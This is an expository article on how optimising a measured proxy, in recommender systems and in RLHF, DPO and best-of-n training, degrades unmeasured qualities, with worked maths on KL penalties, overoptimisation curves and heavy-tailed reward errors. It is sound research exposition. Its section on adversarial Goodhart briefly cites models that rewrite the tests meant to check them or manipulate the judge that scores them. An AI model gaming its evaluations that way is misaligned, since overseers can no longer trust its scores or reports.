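# How repeated optimisation of a measured objective degrades unmeasured properties, and how such properties can be preserved

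## Measured objectives, unmeasured properties and the training loop

Engineers usually train an AI system to make some number as large as possible. Training requires them to compute that number thousands or millions of times, so they choose something they can measure easily, such as clicks, minutes watched, or the score that a second model gives to an answer. The number leaves out much of what they care about because they have no such measure for it. Economists noticed decades ago that a measure can lose its value once people make it a target. AI safety researchers have since studied the same effect in machine learning. They ask what happens to the omitted qualities as optimisation continues, and which training methods keep them from getting worse.

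Recommender systems, the programs that decide which video or post a user sees next, are a familiar example. Suppose a video platform ranks videos only by expected watch time, though its owners also want viewers to come across a range of subjects and to be glad afterwards of the time they spent. In a small experiment reported in *WatchLens* (Kim and Lee, 2026), thirty university students used a short-video site for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. On two days the site recommended, beside each video, others from the same category, and on the other two it drew evenly from all five categories in a pool of 1,000 videos. Median viewing per session was 1,078.5 seconds with the similar videos and 700.2 seconds with the varied ones. This suggests that a system choosing between these two lists to maximise watch time alone would recommend the similar videos.

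Engagement and diversity do not always conflict. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment at Netflix in which better recommendations raised engagement and moved viewing away from the most popular titles, towards moderately popular ones that suited each user better. This is diversity across the catalogue, which could increase even if each viewer still watched a narrow range of titles. The evidence on well-being is more indirect. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking put first for each of 806 users with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The engagement-ranked tweets left users feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and users did not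 prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected.

The *true objective* is everything the designers care about, including what they cannot measure or write down. The *proxy* is the measured objective they optimise in its place, here watch time. An *unmeasured property* matters to the true objective but is not part of the proxy, even if someone could measure it with effort. The formal model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) includes a recommender with four properties. The paper describes advertising revenue as straightforward to measure, content diversity as costly to measure, and community well-being as extremely challenging to measure.

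The *policy* is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs or actions. For a given user, it assigns a probability to every list of videos it might show. The *reference policy* is the model before the current optimisation. Researchers measure how far the policy has moved from it.

U(x, y) is the true value of output y for input x, and R(x, y) is its proxy score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a proxy misspecified when it doesn't rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. A proxy that gave every output twice its true value would do no harm because it keeps the order the same, but one that scored a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one would be harmful.

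### One round of reinforcement learning from human feedback

Language models have no ready-made metric like watch time, so developers have to build a proxy. A standard way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the process step by step.

The process starts from the reference policy, a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. For each prompt x, it generates two answers, y₀ and y₁, and a judge, normally a person, picks the better one. Wolf and his co-authors instead used a *gold reward model*, a much larger model whose scores stand in for true quality, so that they could check true quality at any point in training.

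Next, developers fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a single score. The judgements are comparisons and the score is a number, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y₀ beats y₁ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices the judges made. Only differences in score matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

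Properties are lost at this stage. A property that did not influence the judges can affect R only by accident, and all those that did are combined into one number. Wang et al. give the example of a flawed evaluator that assigns the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

Developers then optimise the policy. It generates answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model learned from answers that the reference policy wrote, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy, the reward for an answer becomes

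R(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the policy now makes much likelier than the reference policy did has to earn the difference with a higher score.

### How far the policy moves

Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm in that penalty is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler) of the policy from the reference policy:

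KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), with the sum over all answers y

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If a policy drops answers that made up half of the reference policy's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, its divergence from the reference policy is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If it keeps only answers that made up a thousandth of the probability and multiplies their probabilities by 1,000, the divergence is about 6.9 nats.

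Training with the penalty thus amounts to choosing π to maximise

average of R(x, y) under π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

and this problem has an exact solution. Call it q:

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β), and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms of this equation and solving for R gives R = β · log(q/π₀) + β · log Z(x). Substituting that into the penalised objective gives β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on the policy π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals q, so q is optimal.

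The exponential makes the outcome very sensitive to β. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Wolf and his co-authors set β to 0.0001. Their policies reached a distance of 200 nats from the reference policy, where the penalty subtracts only 0.02 points, so the number of training steps probably did more than the penalty to limit how far the policies moved.

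The solution multiplies the probabilities of two answers with the same score by the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same. At the exact optimum, an unmeasured property therefore changes only through its association with the score. In the video example, varied lists become less common because they tend to hold viewers for less time. Among lists with equal expected watch time, the share of varied ones would not change. Real training only approximates this optimum, and an update that raises the score may also disturb other behaviour, so the formula does not guarantee what a finite training run will do.

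A simpler way to optimise a proxy involves no training at all. In *best-of-n*, the reference policy generates n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score:

y = the yᵢ with the largest R(x, yᵢ), where y₁, …, yₙ are independent draws from π₀

Its divergence from the reference policy is easy to work out. Rank all possible answers by score on a scale u from 0 to 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws then has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

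KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

provided that ties are negligible. Sixteen draws move the distribution 1.8 nats and a thousand draws 5.9. Getting to 200 nats this way would take around 10⁸⁷ draws, so best-of-n in practice stays much closer to the reference policy than reinforcement learning can go.

### Goodhart's law

The idea that optimising a measure spoils it is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control it. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper, lists it as the first reference to what became *Goodhart's law*. Most people now quote a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving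 ratings’* (1997), an article on audit in British universities. Strathern's wording builds on a sentence that Keith Hoskin had published the year before.

Neither wording explains why the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for favourable noise. *New paper* (2018), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses basketball as an example. Height helps, but a random seven-foot person would probably play worse than a much shorter star. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values of the proxy at which its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder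 and needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two mechanisms to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and treats extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy by changing something that does not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes how this could happen in RLHF. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

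In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits someone's reliance on the proxy. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect the money. In 2022, Gao and his co-authors thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their results might not carry over to stronger ones. A 2026 survey by Wang and his co-authors includes models that rewrite the tests meant to check them or manipulate the judge that scores them.

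### What "repeated optimisation" can mean

People use the phrase for practices that affect unmeasured properties in different ways.

Developers may run more training steps against one fixed proxy. The proxy keeps its original errors and omissions, while the policy moves further from the answers on which the proxy was reliable. True quality typically rises for a while and then falls.

They may also refit the proxy to new data. After optimising the policy, they collect judgements on its latest answers, fit a new reward model and optimise again. One such cycle is a *round*. Wolf and his co-authors ran four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps each, so every round also included further steps against a fixed proxy. Refitting makes the reward model more accurate on the kinds of answers the policy now produces, and in their experiments the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds but did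 not close. Refitting cannot add information that is missing from the judgements. If judges have no way to check an answer's sources, the reward model will not measure the quality of those sources, even in the fourth round.

Refitting can even work against an unmeasured property that someone is trying to protect. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted its users to sleep. It tried to reduce late-night use by promoting clips between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. In the randomised experiment, late-night use rose by 14.75%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Their explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that it learned from the campaign's data that this content kept them watching.

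Finally, developers can revise the proxy to include a property it omitted. YouTube has done this at least twice. Its recommender relied on clicks until the company saw that people often clicked on a video and did not watch it. In 2012 it added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. Later it decided that some watch time was more valuable than the rest, so it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, such revisions can, under assumptions about how the system uses resources, yield steady gains where a fixed incomplete proxy eventually does harm. The revised objective is still a proxy, however, and YouTube has to estimate part of it. Most viewers do not fill in a survey for every video, so YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings they would have given and holds back some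 of the real responses to check its accuracy.

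## How true quality rises and then falls under a fixed proxy

When developers keep optimising a policy against one fixed proxy, true quality often improves at first and then gets worse. This can happen with only three possible answers to one prompt. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes a reference policy that gives answer A 49% of the time, answer B 49% and answer C 2%. Their true quality is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The proxy gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to a spurious feature that raised scores in the preference data but doesn't help users. C has much more of this feature than A or B, so the proxy scores are 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C. The proxy correctly ranks A above B, but it ranks C, the worst answer, slightly above A, the best.

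The previous section's formula for the optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales, so a larger 1/β means harder optimisation. Gans gives the true quality at the start and in the limit, and the values in between can be calculated from the formula.

| 1/β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Expected proxy | Expected true quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
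| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.918 | 0.014 | 0.068 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.3 |
| no limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.9 |

The proxy scores A 0.14 points above B, and C only 0.02 above A, so optimisation removes B long before it promotes C. At 1/β = 30, the odds of A over B have grown 67-fold, while the odds of C over A have not even doubled. Almost all the movement up to that point is from B, a mediocre answer, to A, a good one. Once B is gone, any further gain in the proxy has to come from replacing A with C. True quality peaks near 1/β = 29 and drops below its starting value at about 121. The expected proxy rises only from 0.62 to 0.64 during the whole decline.

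A short calculation shows where the turn comes. Differentiating expected true quality with respect to 1/β gives

rate of change of E[U] = E[U · R] − E[U] · E[R]

with the averages taken over the policy at that point. The right-hand side is the covariance of true quality and proxy. In the example it is about 0.01 at the start, reaches zero near 1/β = 29 and is negative from then on. A positive correlation on the reference policy's answers therefore guarantees only that the first small amount of optimisation helps. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) makes a similar first-order argument for training by gradient steps.

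Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists the patterns that Khalaf and colleagues derived in 2025 for methods that select among a model's outputs: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Which pattern occurs depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours, and finding this out for a real language model requires experiments.

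### Measuring the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the founding experiment of this line of work, used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgements, which are too expensive to collect at many points in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton took this model, which has 6 billion parameters, from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT work and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and recorded the gold score along the way.

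Gold scores rose and then fell under both methods. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and shift the scores so that the reference policy averages zero. The curves that fitted were

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the runs, and this β is not the penalty strength above. Broadly, α sets how fast quality improves and β how soon it stops improving. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

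Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β · exp(α/β − 1)

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. Best-of-n peaks at d = 1.25, a KL divergence of 1.6 nats, which takes about 12 draws and gives a gold score of 0.63. With 1,000 draws the score falls to 0.07, and at around 1,400 draws the selected answers are no better than the reference policy's. Reinforcement learning with the same constants peaks at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, and loses all its gains only at 148 nats. The constants are invented and the fitted ones differ between methods, so comparing the heights of the two peaks means little.

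In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. Best-of-n only chooses among answers generated by the reference policy, whereas PPO starts each step from the policy produced by the last one, and without a KL penalty its distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A KL distance that is safe for one method may therefore be far too large for another. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and his co-authors plotted gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

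### What moves the peak

With larger reward models, true quality peaked later and higher. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α stayed almost the same across reward-model sizes, while β fell smoothly as size increased. Because β sits inside an exponential, a small reduction in it shifts the peak considerably. In the invented case, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises its height from 1.8 to 2.2.

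More preference data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons brought a large gain, while training on the same ones four times brought none. Gao and his co-authors found no clean formula for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one: the best achievable gain in true quality grows as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. In their model the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others, so no policy can do better than to pick the best answer among those. The expected maximum of N normal draws is about σ√(2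 log N), and this is where the square root of a logarithm comes from. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

σ · √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score as M went from 600 to 300,000. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. Under either of the first two forms, each extra label raises the peak score by less than the one before. For example, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 11%.

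Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. Gao et al. had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They compared only two sizes, both far smaller than current models, so this is weak evidence about what a much more capable policy would do.

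At any given distance from the reference policy, runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score than runs without one, but the same gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance, much as stopping training early would have done. This result may depend on the training settings. Later work on bounds from distance penalties covers this more fully.

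### Training on preferences without a reward model

Some widely used methods have no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses the equation R = β · log(π/π₀) + β · log Z from the previous section, which writes the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. The Z terms cancel when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the judges' choices.

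Over-optimisation also occurs with direct alignment algorithms such as DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. They tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, all three at seven penalty strengths. Their measure of true quality was the win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference policy. With loose penalties, most of the largest models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

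The 2022 reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The best-of-n form, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The evidence for the rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact formula.

Without a reward model, the explanation has to lie in the preference data. Rafailov and colleagues point out that comparisons constrain only the relative odds of the answers compared. Suppose judges compare the same two answers twice and prefer each one once. If the reference policy made the two equally likely, any policy that keeps them equally likely minimises the DPO loss. That includes a policy that gives each answer 50%, but also one that gives each 1% and puts the other 98% on a third answer that no judge saw. Training data are always sparse compared with the number of possible answers, so there are many unjudged answers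 to which probability can shift in this way. In the experiments, correcting for answer length, which DPO tends to inflate, changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

### When quality collapses and when it levels off

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) reports one of the steepest collapses in true quality among the recent tests, under a proxy that did not measure correctness. Sahoo and Shenk trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, and rewarded it for three surface features of legal writing: citations, jargon and length. They instructed the model to end each response with a line stating its answer. The proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 0.500, which is chance level, to 0.072.

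Most of this fall consists of missing answers. The share of responses with a readable answer line dropped from 90% to 11%. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, but the training set-up cut every response off at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Responses grew until they reached this limit, so the last line may have been lost. Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether this happened or the model learned not to answer, and they suggest repeating the evaluation with a higher limit. The model was right in 66% of the roughly 35 cases where it still answered, compared with 56% before training. Those cases are too few to show that its legal ability survived, and the study covers only one model and one training run.

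Accuracy fell without rising first. On a separate set of 84 questions, it was 0.50 after 15 training steps, 0.44 after 30 and 0.33 after 45. This is unsurprising given the covariance rule, because even before training, a surface score that depended mostly on length was slightly negatively correlated with correctness. There was therefore no early period when higher proxy scores went with better answers.

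The choice of outcome measure can hide a collapse like this. During training, Sahoo and Shenk logged +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, and the average stayed close to zero. The reported rates on the 320 test questions imply an average of 0.10 before training and about 0.04 after it. A model that guesses at random and one that never answers both score about zero, so someone who saw only the training average would conclude that quality had stayed flat.

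Richer proxies tend to fail later and less completely. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports runs that used a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, as the proxy. On medical questions, the gold score rose to 31.2% near step 240, then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Proxies also hold up better when they are trained on more information from their source. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, a proxy trained only on an expert model's numerical scores was over-optimised within 200 steps of each update. A proxy also trained on the expert's written feedback was considerably more robust.

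In other runs quality stops improving without getting worse, as in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), where gold reward levelled off. One possible cause is that the proxy is not misleading but contains no further information about quality, so more optimisation only moves probability between answers that are equally good on average. The theory of Aouad and colleagues predicts this. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons, so it is correct on average for whichever answers it favours. A trained reward model is not guaranteed to have this property.

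Alternatively, the policy may have stopped moving. The 2022 experiments suggest that a KL penalty can hold it near the point where true quality peaks, beyond which quality would fall. The two plateaus look the same on a chart, but the second calls for more caution because a weaker penalty or a longer run could bring on the decline. Rerunning the training with a weaker penalty is a fairly easy way to tell them apart.

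### A gold reward model is also a proxy

Nearly all of these curves rely on a model to judge what is good. Gao and his co-authors state that their set-up captures the mismatch between the proxy and the gold labels, but not any mismatch between those labels and what people want. The second mismatch matters more for preserving unmeasured properties.

Suppose true value is G + H, where G is everything the gold model scores and H is a property it omits. The gold curve shows only the average of G. If H is falling where that curve peaks, true value is falling too, because G is momentarily flat there. True value therefore peaked earlier, and stopping optimisation at the top of the gold curve would be too late.

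Suppose the "true quality" column in the three-answer example is only a gold score, and the answers also have a property it omits, such as candour about their own uncertainty, at 0.3 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.5 for C. As 1/β increases from 0 to 30, the gold score rises from 0.743 to 0.862, but average candour falls from 0.598 to 0.322 because optimisation has replaced B with A. If the two count equally, the policy has become worse overall while its gold score has improved. The omitted property could also have improved, and the gold curve would not show that either.

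Gold models also make mistakes about what they do score. Gao and his co-authors print the best-of-n answers to the riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the proxy selected "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000 draws, it selected an answer about potholes as a structural vulnerability that damages passing vehicles, which has a gold score of 0.55. Averaging over many prompts smooths out random errors like this, but it does not remove a consistent bias toward a certain style of answer.

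Errors that the gold model shares with the proxy are harder to detect. In the 2022 experiments, both models used the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxy's only training signal about quality came from the gold model's labels. The 2022 paper mentions correlation between reward models as a reason the synthetic results might not carry over to real ones. If both models overrate confident prose, a policy that drifts towards it raises both scores, and the gap between them understates how far true quality has fallen.

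A falling gold score also needs careful interpretation, because a gold model, like a proxy, becomes less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that give their verdicts as text. In one run, the policy's proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The paper describes this as a divergence between two raters and does not claim that people would see a loss of quality.

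Checking answers against known facts avoids some of these problems, since accuracy on a yes-or-no question does not depend on a model's judgement, but it still measures only one property. After training on the surface proxy, the legal model cited about ten times as many authorities as before. Sahoo and Shenk extracted 12 case names from its responses to the 84 separate questions, and one of them, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. All 12 passed an automatic format check. Neither the proxy nor the accuracy score measured whether the cases exist, and finding out would require looking each one up in a legal database.

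## Why a high score selects for measurement error

In regressional Goodhart, picking the answers with the highest proxy scores also favours answers whose scores overestimate their quality. The damage depends on how large these errors can get and whether bad answers tend to have larger errors.

### Normally distributed errors

Draw an answer at random from the reference policy. Call its true value V, its proxy score P and the error in the score E, so that P = V + E. Suppose V and E are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviations σV and σE. Among answers with score p, the density of true value v is proportional to

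exp(−v²/(2σV²)) · exp(−(p − v)²/(2σE²))

The first factor reflects how common answers of value v are, and the second how likely an error of p − v is. The exponent is quadratic in v, so this is another normal distribution. Its mean lies at its peak, where v/σV² = (p − v)/σE². Solving for v gives

expected true value at score p = p · σV² / (σV² + σE²)

If the true value and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, true value makes up half of a score on average. The best of 16 draws then has an average score of 2.5 and an average true value of 1.25. For the best of 1,000 draws, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. If σE is 2 instead, true value makes up a fifth of a score on average, and the best of 1,000 draws has an average score of 7.2 but an average true value of 1.4. With a perfect proxy, that average true value would be 3.2.

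True value still rises with the score, only more slowly, so selection for error alone cannot explain a fall in true value. The same holds for a policy trained with a KL penalty. If true value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy's average true value equals the square root of its KL divergence, which Gao et al. call d. Average true value is therefore a straight line in d, without the term that eventually lowers it in their curves.

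If true value and error are jointly normal, expected true value changes linearly with the score, so it cannot rise and then fall. This holds even if true value and error are correlated. If their covariance is c, the slope is (σV² + c)/(σV² + σE² + 2c). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the same coefficient for answers above a high threshold. The slope is negative if c is below −σV², and higher-scoring answers are then worse on average from the start.

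Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, even while their average true value keeps rising. A weak correlation among the best-scoring answers therefore doesn't show that further optimisation is doing harm.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Rare but very large errors have a different effect. Suppose V is normal with standard deviation 1, and the proxy is exact except for a glitch that adds 10 points to one answer in 1,000, regardless of its quality. The table shows what happens if a developer keeps only answers that score at least t. The KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the share of answers kept.

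| Threshold t | Share of kept answers with the glitch | Average true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.52 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.27 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.89 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 | 6.9 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 6.9 |

As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected answers peaks at about 2.4 and then falls back to the reference policy's level. It falls because only about one answer in 32,000 deserves a score of 4, so glitched answers outnumber good ones among those selected. It does not drop below the reference level because the glitch is equally likely to affect good and bad answers. With thresholds well above 10, true value would rise again, since selection would then favour the best of the glitched answers. If errors have no size limit and very large ones are common enough, true value never recovers.

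*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes "common enough" precise. A variable X is *heavy-tailed* if exp(tx) · Pr(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t. This means the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed. Distributions that are not heavy-tailed, such as the normal and the exponential, are called *light-tailed*.

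Their central theorem assumes that the reference policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For any target score and any KL limit, however small, some policy then reaches the target on average within the limit. If true value is light-tailed, its average under such policies approaches a level no higher than the reference policy's as the KL divergence goes to zero. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. These results do not require error and true value to be independent.

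In the proof, the answers that score above t receive a total probability of c/t, so they add roughly c or more to the average score. The KL divergence is about (c/t) · log(1/Pr(P > t)). Under heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1. The reference policy then scores above a million once in 10¹⁸ answers. A new policy produces such answers once in 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 1,500 and its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.034 nats, though 999 of every 1,000 answers are no better than before.

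When scores are normally distributed, raising the average through rare, very high scores requires more KL divergence than shifting the whole distribution. If the standard deviation is 1, a policy could gain about one point by scoring above 10 in a tenth of its answers, which requires 5 nats. Moving the whole distribution up by one gives the same gain and requires only half a nat. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average score.

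Light tails alone don't guarantee good results. By another of their theorems, if true value and error are light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper bound, average true value grows without limit as the penalty strength β goes to zero. The formula for the optimal policy suggests why. It multiplies each answer's probability by exp(P/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(E/β). Under independence the two factors act separately, so true value ends up exactly as high as it would with a perfect proxy at the same β, and the error only makes the policy move further than it needed to.

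This argument requires exp(E/β) to have a finite average. Normal errors meet this condition at every β, but exponential errors fail it when β is small enough, even though they count as light-tailed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied threshold selection with exponential errors and true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Above a score of 1, the distribution of true value no longer depends on the score. If the average error is 0.5, the average true value rises from 0.5 with no selection and levels off at 0.66, however strict the selection becomes.

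They also estimate how selective one can safely be when errors follow a power law. If score and true value have a correlation of 0.9, selecting a smaller group than roughly the top half can already be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were, but a model that writes ordinary text is a more realistic reference policy than one that produces random tokens.

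Random samples provide little evidence about extreme scores, so they also searched directly for inputs that Starling rated highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. That is far less gain for the divergence than the theorem's policies achieve with heavy tails. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

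More recent work also finds that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore created heavy tails by raising the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This keeps the ranking of answers the same but makes extreme scores far more influential. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores with a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. A proxy's ranking of answers is therefore not enough to predict the effect of training on it. Zhang and colleagues also found that heavier tails can emerge during training when a policy exploits weaknesses in the reward model.

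The theorem proves that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but it doesn't prove that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, score and KL divergence will more likely grow together, which may let true value grow too. They are more worried about set-ups that cap KL divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it near a target. Once the average score is large, a policy can exploit more extreme measurement errors by letting the quality of its other answers fall. A bounded reward would prevent unlimited scores, but it can introduce new errors. If a developer clips the profits and losses that a trading agent is rewarded for, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

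### Errors that depend on quality

If real reward models have light-tailed errors, the falls described in the previous section need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true value are not independent. Features that make a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer worse, as the spurious feature does in Gans's three-answer example.

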